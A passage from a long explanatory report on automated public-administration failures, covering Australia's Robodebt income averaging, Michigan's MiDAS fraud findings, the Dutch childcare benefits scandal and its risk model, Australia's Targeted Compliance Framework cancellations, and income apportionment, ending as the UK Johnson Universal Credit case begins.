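Robodebt's software did what its designers intended. A tester who compared the program with its specification would have found that it divided correctly and sent the letters on time. Many of the errors in Colorado arose when programmers turned policy into code, but Robodebt's error was in the policy itself. Only a test against the statute could have exposed it, and Nina's case would have been enough for that test.

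The automation also contributed to the harm. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes royal commission findings that the department had used averaging before, but never in this way. An official with Nina's file could have telephoned her employer or wondered why a casual worker's income looked so even, but the software could not. The commission called it "extremely rigid" because its rules allowed only predefined actions, as iTnews reported in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Officials applying the same premise by hand would also have acted unlawfully, but they could hardly have applied it to hundreds of thousands of people in four years.

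The designers could have built the burden of proof into the program. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre in Sydney, argued in a submission to the commission that such legal requirements can be turned into technical ones, starting with the rule that the decision-maker must prove its case. At step 4, the program would then have closed Nina's case or passed it to an official with instructions to get her payroll records. This would have eliminated much of the expected saving.

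The designers also had warning about the premise that people on benefits have steady incomes. Carney points out that data the departments already held contradicted it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had published guidance on automated decisions years earlier, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) describes the scheme as a clear departure from that guidance.

### Five years of warnings

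Government lawyers identified the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed the idea in 2014 to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. Policy staff there added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

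In February 2015, officials told the ministers concerned that Social Services believed the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon after did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the method of assessing income would stay the same, which the royal commission found to be false. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had apparently reversed. Morrison has rejected the commission's findings against him.

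Some people who received the letters appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. By the end of May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, each of which cancelled only one person's debt. The government did not change the scheme or appeal to a court, where a judge could have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so other people with averaged debts had no way of knowing that anyone had won.

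Carney, who decided some of these cases as a tribunal member, writes in *The Automated Welfare State* that the government "gamed" this kind of review. The tribunal corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. Carney isn't neutral, but Murphy also criticised the government, concluding that it could have prevented much of the hardship by following the decisions or appealing them.

The Ombudsman investigated as complaints increased in early 2017. Its report criticised the letters and the lack of help for recipients but did not find averaging unlawful. Beach recounts that the commission later found the report had been procured by deception involving the Department of Social Services. The Ombudsman had depended on the department for information, and its report lent the scheme some credibility.

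The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. It found that the minister in charge of Centrelink instead used the media in a way that discouraged criticism and undermined people who complained. This also made errors harder to detect, because complaints are one of the few ways to discover that a system's conclusions about people are wrong.

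Litigation ended Robodebt. In *Amato*, a test case about one woman's debt, the government conceded on 27 November 2019 that the debt was invalid. Eight days earlier, the law firm Gordon Legal had started a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the class action otherwise. Most of the debts were too small to justify a lawsuit, and most of the debtors could not afford one.

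### Refunds and two settlements

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everything it had collected on averaged debts, and it later cancelled the unpaid ones. The class action settled that November, on the first day of the trial. The government agreed to pay another 112 million dollars, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. This came to an average of less than 300 dollars for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified. In approving the settlement, Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

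A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022, and Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, delivered its report in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The commission also made public thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen, including some on the early legal advice.

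Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used these documents to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knew that an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was unlawful and to the harm it would do. The government settled in 2025, before any court ruled on the claim, and Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

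Under the Knox settlement, the government pays up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the earlier 112 million. Up to 475 million of the new money is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. If the government took more from people than they owed, they can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. Others who had an averaged debt can get 1,000 dollars if they show that it harmed them. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

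About 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Individual assessments may take until July 2028. The company that helped fund the case has appealed over the 35 million dollars that Beach allowed as its share, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

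The compensation needed its own legislation because Centrelink could otherwise have counted the payments as income and reduced the recipients' benefits. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026, and it received royal assent the next day. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), it exempts the payments from income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, and from rules that let the government recover benefits out of compensation. The Department of Social Services announced in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that an income tax exemption is to follow by the middle of 2027.

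SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars. That figure appears to include about a billion dollars in debts the government claimed but never collected, and 751 million that it collected and then refunded. The two settlements, worth about 660 million dollars, better measure what the scheme cost beyond the refunds, though they exclude the costs of administration and the inquiry.

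### MiDAS: from an average to an accusation

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system handled unemployment claims, but it became notorious for its findings of fraud. Until August 2015, it could find fraud without any official looking at the case.

Employers in Michigan reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported their earnings week by week. MiDAS spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. If a claimant had reported no earnings for some of those weeks, the software treated the difference as a sign of fraud. A federal appeals court described this process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against agency officials and the companies that had worked on the system.

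Suppose a waitress earns 5,200 US dollars in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Her average weekly earnings over the 13 weeks are 400 dollars, so each of her nine truthful reports of zero earnings looks false. Nina had the same problem, and it affects anyone who loses a job in the middle of a quarter, as most people who claim unemployment benefits do.

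Fraud also requires intent, which wage records cannot show. The agency therefore asked claimants, in a multiple-choice questionnaire posted to their online accounts, whether they had intentionally given false information. It did not explain why it suspected them. Claimants who did not reply within ten days, or who gave certain answers, were automatically classified as having committed fraud. Many of them had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

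Robodebt and MiDAS both treated an average as a fact about a particular week or fortnight and shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. MiDAS went further because it took a recipient's silence as proof of lying, while Robodebt took it only as proof that money was owed.

The agency reopened the cases after people sued. Its first review covered 22,427 findings of fraud that the computer had made alone, and in 93% of them the agency found no fraud. A fuller review in 2017 produced these results:

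| How MiDAS cases were decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

"Wrong" means that the finding of fraud did not stand. Some of these people may still have received too much by mistake. The two rows may contain different kinds of case, so the gap between them does not measure how much the officials helped. Still, officials took part in more than 22,000 decisions, and nearly half of those were wrong. An official who sees only a flag and an unanswered questionnaire has little reason to disagree with the software.

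By 2017 the agency had refunded about 21 million dollars, but compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had seized, brought a class action in 2015, and the state argued that he had filed too late. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from the seizure of the money, not from the notice of fraud. In 2022 the court held that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, which includes proper notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to pay 20 million dollars that October.

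### What the simple formula was worth

Both systems made decisions very hard to contest, even though their rules were explicit. Robodebt's letters mentioned the right to a review, but they did not explain averaging well enough for most people to see what had gone wrong. Carney contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme in which officials explained the figures and let people correct them at once. A trace like the one for Nina's debt would be short, and a recipient who saw her 13,000 dollars divided by 26 would probably have spotted the mistake. MiDAS gave people even less information, and it is hard to rebut a suspicion without knowing its basis.

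The explicit formula did make errors easier to detect, at least once it was public. Anyone can test it with an invented case such as Nina's, and a single counterexample shows that the method is unsound for everybody with an uneven income. Lawyers did not need the source code or statistics on thousands of decisions to show this. Murphy's declarations could set out the fault in four conditions that apply to every debt of the same kind.

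A language model assessing the files one by one might have made scattered errors instead, producing fewer false debts but leaving no single flaw to prove in court. If its prompt included an instruction to average income, people could challenge that instruction about as easily as Robodebt's formula, provided the agency disclosed it.

A weakness of this argument is that the formula was just as simple in 2014, when government lawyers first objected to it. Nobody needed better tools to find the flaw. The people who knew about it did not stop the scheme. Judges and others with the power to make them stop heard about the flaw late.

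Finding the people affected was also harder than it should have been for a systematic error. The class action had to separate debts based on averaging from those that Centrelink had based on payslips, either from the start or after a recalculation. Murphy accepted that Centrelink's records were not organised this way and that sorting them required manual inspection. If the system had stored the basis of each debt along with its amount, a database search could have done most of the sorting.

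Accountability came late in both countries, and mostly as payments from public funds. In Australia, Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for what its officials did, but no court has tried the claim that five senior officials committed misfeasance. The formula could prove that the debts were unlawful, but not who had known this. To find out, the royal commission had to collect more than 958,000 documents and question 115 witnesses.

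## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a strict rule, a risk model and mass recovery

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration made parents repay whole years of childcare allowance because of small gaps in their payments or paperwork. It treated many of them as fraudsters. The affair brought down the government of Mark Rutte in January 2021, and people often cite it as a case of harm done by an algorithm. A learned model did play a part, but so did a legal rule and several office practices, and each did its own kind of damage:

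| Part of the affair | What it was | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| "All or nothing" repayment | Explicit rule, resting on one reading of the law | Debts far larger than the parent's mistake |
| Risk classification model | Learned from past applications | Discrimination in who got checked |
| List of suspected fraudsters | Officials' entries in a database | Suspicion that nobody had tested |
| Stopping payments to whole groups | Human practice | Parents lost the allowance before anyone examined their case |
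| Refusing payment plans | Human practice | Years of poverty, and seized cars and homes |

### A shortfall of 500 euros

The allowance began in 2005 and covers part of a family's childcare costs, with a larger share for families on lower incomes. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents pay the rest, officially called the personal contribution.

Suppose that Rosa's contract with a childminder costs 12,000 euros for the year. On her income the allowance covers 90%, so she receives 10,800 euros in advances and has to add 1,200. She passes on all the advances but can afford only 700 euros of her own share. The childminder has received 11,500 euros, 500 less than the contract requires. What Rosa owes the tax administration depends on the rule it applies:

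| Rule | Allowance for the year | Rosa repays |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 10,800 |
| 90% of what she really paid | 10,350 | 450 |
| Take back only the missing contribution | 10,300 | 500 |

Until late 2019, the tax administration used the first rule. For the same shortfall, a better-off parent with an allowance of 40% would have had to repay 4,800 euros, so the poorest parents had to repay the most.

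Real cases could be even more disproportionate. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, describes a parent whose childcare cost 11,891 euros in 2013 and who could prove payments of 11,775.56. Because of the 115.44 euro gap, less than 1%, the tax administration set the whole allowance at zero. Parents also had no right to any allowance if the contract lacked a signature, the hourly rate or the number of hours, because in law there was then no contract. Nor could parents restore the allowance by paying the missing amount later, since a contribution for 2008 paid in 2013 came too late to count.

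Old records made such gaps more likely. The computer system that the tax administration used until 2011 was so poor that officials could check claims only after awarding the allowance, sometimes five years later.

### How the strict reading took hold

No statute explicitly denied all benefit to a parent who had paid 96% of the childcare bill. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on proposed Dutch laws and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office made so many payments that it had to handle them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this.

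In 2009 the tax administration consulted the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, about parents who had not paid their contribution. The State Advocate thought a partial allowance was possible and that officials should judge each case on its merits, but called the strict option "arguable". The tax administration chose the strict option because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. The government document describing the decision does not make clear who made it. Officials later extended the rule from unpaid contributions to administrative mistakes.

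The comparison with a machine does not justify choosing the strict rule, because the proportionate rule uses the same figures and adds only one multiplication, so a computer can apply it just as fast. Mass processing made it harder to consider Rosa's circumstances, but it did not require a debt of 10,800 euros.

The tax administration made a better argument to the Council of State in 2019. If parents who overstate their costs risk only a correction, they may take the chance that they won't be checked. This is a real problem for any system that pays benefits in advance. But the strict rule imposed the same loss on parents who overstated their costs and parents who fell behind on paying them, so it was a poor way to deter overstatement. The court accepted that the rule had a preventive purpose but found the consequence too severe.

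### A model that chose whom to check

In 2013 Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised more checks before payment, which a new computer system had made possible. The system picked out suspect applications with a *risk classification model* that used several dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials then examined the selected applications by hand and could demand more documents.

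One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this indicator made the processing improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

Suppose a thousand Dutch and a thousand foreign parents claim the allowance, and 200 in each group have made a small mistake like Rosa's. Because of such an indicator, the model sends 5% of the Dutch and 15% of the foreign applications to an official. If the model is no better than chance at spotting mistakes within each group, officials will find 10 among the Dutch parents and 30 among the foreign ones. Three times as many foreign parents will lose their allowance, although both groups were equally careful. If developers then retrain the model on these results and count every unchecked application as correct, foreign parents will appear three times as likely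 to make mistakes.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) described the use of nationality as racial profiling. It also objected that officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score. The officials in Michigan who reviewed MiDAS's fraud flags were in a similar position.

Nobody could have found the discrimination by reading a list of rules, the way Citron found Colorado's errors by reading its release notes. But anyone with access to the model's inputs could see that nationality was an indicator, and the regulator did not need to reconstruct every score to object to it. An outsider could not easily tell how much nationality had counted in any one parent's selection.

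### Suspicion by list and by group

The list of suspected fraudsters was separate from the risk model, though accounts often merge the two. Tax officials used the list to record signs of possible fraud, and it came to include more than 270,000 people, many of them wrongly. It involved no learning or calculation, and the harm came from officials who treated an entry as if somebody had verified it. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021 for its handling of nationality data and 3.7 million in 2022 for the list.

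Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they used. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch "facilitators" who organised fraud on a large scale. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, the benefits office could stop the allowance of every parent who used it, sometimes without warning, and examine the parents only afterwards. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which they assumed that 80% of a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. The House of Representatives' inquiry found no figures to support this ratio.

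In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators consulted the prosecution service and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the organisation. The benefits office still pursued the parents. By the end of 2019, the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents.

The tax administration also had a financial incentive to find incorrect awards. It received 25 million euros for additional checks, on condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting benefits awarded incorrectly. An official who found a parent's paperwork in order contributed nothing to this target. The directorate ran the benefits office on this basis until 2019.

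### Recovery without a payment plan

A parent with a debt could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration then set monthly instalments the family could afford and stopped collecting them after two years, even if part of the debt remained. For three more years, it could deduct the rest from the family's benefits and tax refunds.

If officials thought the debt probably resulted from "malice or gross negligence", they refused a personal payment plan and demanded the full amount in 24 equal instalments. Rosa would have had to pay 450 euros a month. With a personal plan of 50 euros a month, she would have paid 1,200 euros in two years. If she had made the same mistake three years in a row, the instalments would have risen to 1,350 euros a month.

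Parents who could not keep up with repayments risked losing their car or home. The label could also bar them from debt counselling, and other organisations that saw it regarded them as fraudsters. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) describes a woman who had to pay 1,500 euros a month, more than she earned. Her family's debt grew from 30,000 to 170,000 euros, and the authorities took both daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. That figure does not measure how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

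Officials applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. They rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan because of it, often without a second official looking at the decision. A common reason was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late. The government later examined a random sample and found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, lacked clear evidence, or had never told the parents why.

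The label also depended on the size of the debt, because officials considered malice only above a financial threshold. An inflated debt could therefore expose a parent to the accusation. A 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically, with no verification, to everyone who owed more than 3,000 euros, in order to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone carried out the proposal, but under it Rosa's 500 euros would have been enough for officials to label her malicious without checking.

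### Why appeals failed

Parents had to take their objections to the benefits office first. The office had explained its decisions poorly, took far too long to decide on objections and did not review them independently of the official who had made the original decision. The House of Representatives' inquiry also found that government bodies supplied information, including files for court cases, with a particular legal or political outcome in mind. As a result, some of the information was incomplete or late, and some was never provided.

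Complete records would often have made little difference in court. Rosa could have proved every euro she paid and still lost, because the Council of State held that payments counted only if they covered the whole bill. Under the law, a person whose advance is revised owes the resulting debt in full, and the court concluded from this that the tax administration had no power to reduce a demand. When parents argued that the demands were out of proportion to their mistakes, the court replied that proportionality could not be considered where the law left no choice. Others invoked the human right to property, but the court held that an advance was not yet a possession.

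That provision determines how much of a debt a parent must repay, but not how large the allowance should have been. The strict reading filled this gap by treating parents who had paid part of the bill as if they had paid nothing.

Unlike the Australian government, which avoided a binding ruling on Robodebt for years, the Dutch tax administration sought rulings to set a precedent, and won them. The court's approval removed the remaining doubts inside the government. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior minister responsible, wanted the parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. On 19 December the Council of State upheld full recovery in another ruling. Weekers' officials told him that the law now left no alternative, and he gave in.

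By 2016 the argument had become circular. The tax administration told the court that the law did not allow it to be lenient, and the court agreed, citing its own earlier decisions. The court cited that 2016 ruling in 46 later cases. Zijlstra, a law professor who traced the case law for the inquiry, could not tell from the chain of citations where the court had first adopted this interpretation.

There were warnings outside the courts. In March 2017 a senior legal specialist in the benefits office advised it to compensate the CAF 11 parents, but its managers declined. That August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, called for apologies and compensation. A month later Weekers' successor, Eric Wiebes, assured parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later described under oath as idiotic.

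On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position. It now relied on a provision that links the allowance to childcare costs, and held that a parent who had paid part of those costs could receive part of the allowance. It also required the tax administration to ensure that the consequences were not disproportionate. Parliament had not changed the law on repayment in the meantime. The cabinet introduced proportionate awards by decree that December.

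The episode shows that making a rule explicit does not ensure that people can contest it successfully. For about a decade, everyone in the courtroom understood the rule and could follow the arithmetic, but this helped no one. But because it was one identifiable rule, the court could end it for every parent in a single day. No judge could have done the same for the malice labels, which rested on thousands of separate and often unrecorded judgements.

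### Algorithm scandal or legal scandal?

People who blame an algorithm can cite the regulator's finding of discrimination and the model that helped decide which families officials would investigate. The official inquiries support blaming harsh law and deferential courts as well. The House of Representatives' committee concluded in 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the judiciary had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry in 2024, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), traced much of the misery to wrong choices in designing, applying and amending legislation, and added that the authorities had treated people who made a small mistake as fraudsters. Its chair, van Nispen (2024), said that all three branches of the state had been blind.

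The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, also found failings in every branch of government. Its *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) considered them serious and systemic but thought that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. Parents lost their cases for about ten years before that happened. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) criticised the opinion as evasive.

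The all-or-nothing rule explains most of the size of the debts, and the risk model helps to explain who ended up with them. If officials had chosen applications at random instead of using the model, foreign parents would have faced no more checks than others, but anyone caught with Rosa's shortfall would still have owed 10,800 euros. Without the all-or-nothing rule, the model would still have discriminated, but Rosa would have owed 450 euros. The dates also fit this explanation, since the tax administration adopted the strict reading in 2009, two years before it had the computer system that made large-scale checks before payment possible.

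This makes the legal reading the stronger of the two, but blaming only legislators and judges understates the tax administration's responsibility. The law did not require the administration to choose the strict option in 2009. Stopping the allowance for whole groups was unlawful even by the standards of the time, as the Council of State held in 2017. Officials also called parents malicious without evidence, which no court had ordered them to do.

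It also barely addresses discrimination. The 2020 inquiry is weak evidence on this because its terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles based on nationality. By the end of 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 complaints by individual parents, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on redress. The institute found indirect racial discrimination in 27 of them, direct discrimination in one and none in three. People who complain are not a random sample, so these rulings do not show how widespread the discrimination was, but they mean it cannot be treated as a side issue.

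Officials under pressure to find fraud decided on the group stops and refused the payment plans, so neither label fits those decisions very well. The software let officials record an accusation without giving a reason.

### Redress in 2026

The Ministerie van Financiën reports that 69,577 people had applied for redress by 31 December 2025 and that the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least 30,000 euros. About 60% got that minimum, and the average award was 40,418 euros. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the number of recognised parents at 44,000.

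The budget was 11.3 billion euros in February 2026 and had risen towards 12 billion by October. The basic awards account for about 1.8 billion of this. The rest covers further damages, the cancellation or repayment of debts, payments to more than 100,000 children and to former partners, and an organisation with almost 1,900 full-time posts.

Part of the expense comes from reconstructing what happened to each family. Redress staff first gave every application a quick test, then a full assessment in which they examined the records year by year and listened to the parent's account. The full assessment identified about 14,740 victims whom the first test had missed, a third of all recognised victims. A database search can show whose allowance the tax administration set at zero, but not whether an official had reason to think a parent acted in bad faith.

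Sandra Palmen, one of the officials who warned early about the injustice, is now the minister in charge of redress and aims to finish it by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation most parents choose for their further claims was closing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 and needs to close at least 675. Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about 200 million euros (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

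Independent investigators are looking into a "data vault" at the finance ministry that held sensitive documents and personal data the ministry had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry. Palmen has promised that parents will be told if any of the data turn out to matter for their cases.

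## When the law changes and the system does not

The Dutch Council of State ended the all-or-nothing rule in one day, but a ruling or an amendment takes effect for claimants only when somebody also changes the system that decides their cases. Suppose the city council raises the income limit for the heating grant from 1,400 to 1,500 euros on 1 July. The council's lawyers publish the new text. The programmers work from a list of requested changes, but nobody adds the new limit to it because each department assumes that another has done so. On 1 July the program refuses a single person whose income of 1,450 euros is now within the limit. An outdated rule produces no error message, and the program still passes its tests because their expected answers are outdated too.

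### From "must" to "may"

Unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return for their benefit. Since July 2018, a largely automated scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. After repeated failures a person can enter the "penalty zone", where the next failure costs one week's payment and the one after that costs two. A third failure leads to cancellation, so the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, decides on the penalties.

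Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act governs these penalties. It used to provide that if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". An official who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be if, for example, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

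The software had no step for this second question and cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. An official judged the excuse in every case, but the officials did not consider the second question either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that the cancellations were unlawful for this reason.

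The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the people using the employment service.

### Why nobody changed the software

The department thought it was bringing the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to the software. It told Services Australia this in April 2021, when it sent a draft of the bill. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, the department wrote that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view.

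Nobody in the department compared the new wording with the software. The policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the wording.

Quality checks did not catch the mistake either. The department tested the software against its business rules, the internal instructions programmers work from, which had not changed. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but assumed that the automatic step was lawful.

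| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers notice the problem while advising the department on another matter |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department stops these cancellations but makes no announcement |
| 27 November 2024 | Officials brief the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The head of the department makes a public statement |

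After the first warning, the department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, and weeks or months then passed between steps. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to stop them in March. By waiting until July, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that it was wrong.

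The Ombudsman made seven recommendations:

1. The department should not resume these cancellations until its processes and software comply with the law.
2. It should issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that Parliament had required in the same 2022 act.
3. Both agencies should tell staff, at the start of any legislative drafting, who is responsible for what, including for checking automated systems.
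4. Staff who make these decisions or work on the policy behind them should have yearly training in administrative law, including the use of discretion.
5. Both agencies should check continually that they are running the scheme lawfully.
6. They should plan how to find errors, assess their scale and put them right, if possible for whole groups at once.
7. They should quickly correct automated decisions that could harm vulnerable people, and tell the Ombudsman promptly.

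The third recommendation addresses the cause most directly. Duggan (2026) reports in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the two agencies have since agreed on a protocol for their roles in legislative changes. Duggan, who now heads the department, expects cancellations under section 42AF(2) to resume in early 2027, with an official making the decision. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations reports that the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft in October 2026, more than four years after Parliament required it.

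The system had other problems besides the missed amendment. In April 2020 the department found a fault that kept people in the penalty zone too long, but it did not release a correction until more than three years later. That correction and one for a similar fault together created a new error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. A review by Deloitte found that the system's logic did not match the law or the policy. The review was itself later found to contain errors introduced by a language model.

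The figure of 964 people also covers only one of several powers to cancel payments. The Point (2026) cites an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024. On 26 October 2026, the department resumed cancelling the payments of people who fail to re-engage with employment services within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the department had not shown how it would prevent more unlawful decisions.

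### Wages in the wrong fortnight

Income apportionment was a much older miscalculation, caused by officials misreading the law rather than by a software fault. Until December 2020, Centrelink had to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person earned them. Payslips often covered different dates from the benefit fortnight and did not show which days the person had worked. In such cases, officials spread the total evenly over the days the payslip covered, even if these fell in two benefit fortnights. The law allowed this only for people with regular hours and pay.

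Anderson (2023), in *Lessons in lawfulness*, gives the example of a casual worker with a payslip for 1,400 dollars. Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, supposes that the worker earned 1,120 dollars of this in one benefit fortnight and 280 in the next. Apportionment puts 700 dollars in each. Under the simplified benefit rules used for Nina, with a full benefit of 450 dollars, the results are:

| | First fortnight | Second fortnight | Total benefit |
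|---|---|---|---|
| Wages when earned | 1,120 | 280 | 0 + 360 = 360 |
| Wages apportioned | 700 | 700 | 150 + 150 = 300 |

If Centrelink had paid the correct 360 dollars, a later review using apportionment would produce a debt of 60 dollars. The error can also favour the worker. Someone who earned 560 dollars in the first fortnight and nothing in the second should get 670 dollars, but apportionment gives 720.

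Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the method used real payslips, usually covering a week to a month. Anderson also accepted that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law, whereas those behind Robodebt knew that the law would have to change.

The practice goes back to at least 1991. It became clearly unlawful for most payments in 2003, when the law was amended for a new scheme that let people on benefits keep more of their wages. Officials continued it for another 17 years, until an unrelated reform changed how Centrelink counted wages. An old rule can therefore stay in use after an amendment through officials' habits as well as through code.

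A senator questioned the practice in October 2020, and two tribunal decisions in February 2021 raised the same problem. The agencies did not brief the Ombudsman until two years later. In the meantime, his office was investigating complaints about stalled debt reviews, but Services Australia had not told it why they had stalled. The Ombudsman found that the agencies had been right to take legal advice but had taken unreasonably long to settle their position.

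Anderson (2023) was harsher about the redress in *Accountability in Action*. He reported that about 108,000 reviews, requests for explanations and possible debts were on hold by August 2023. The agencies planned to recalculate a debt only if the person asked for a review, although many people did not know anything was wrong. The agencies had not examined even a sample of old cases. In November 2023, two people convicted in cases that involved apportionment were still serving prison sentences. Anderson suggested that the agencies consider cancelling debts on a large scale, with a separate remedy for people who had already repaid or had been underpaid. The agencies accepted all eight of his recommendations.

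The problem turned out to be far larger than 108,000 cases. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that it could affect 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth 4.4 billion dollars. People had already repaid 97% of these debts. The department argued that recalculating all the debts would occupy thousands of officials for many years.

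In late 2025 Parliament changed the law to fit the old calculations, declaring that apportionment alone did not make a past decision invalid. It also set up a compensation scheme, which is open for applications from 30 January 2026 to 29 January 2027. The minister announced payments based on the size of each debt, with debts below 200 dollars repaid in full and a maximum payment of 600 dollars for debts above 5,000 dollars. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) notes that someone with five debts of 300 dollars could get 1,000 dollars, while someone with a single debt of 15,000 dollars gets 600. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all further claims over apportionment.

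### Two paydays in one month

In the English case of Johnson, the software followed the regulations, and the dispute was over whether the government had to change both. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, depends on the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. The start date of the claim determines these periods. Danielle Johnson's employer paid her on the last working day of the month, close to the end of her assessment period. When the month ended on a weekend, she was paid early, so two salaries fell into one period and none into the next.

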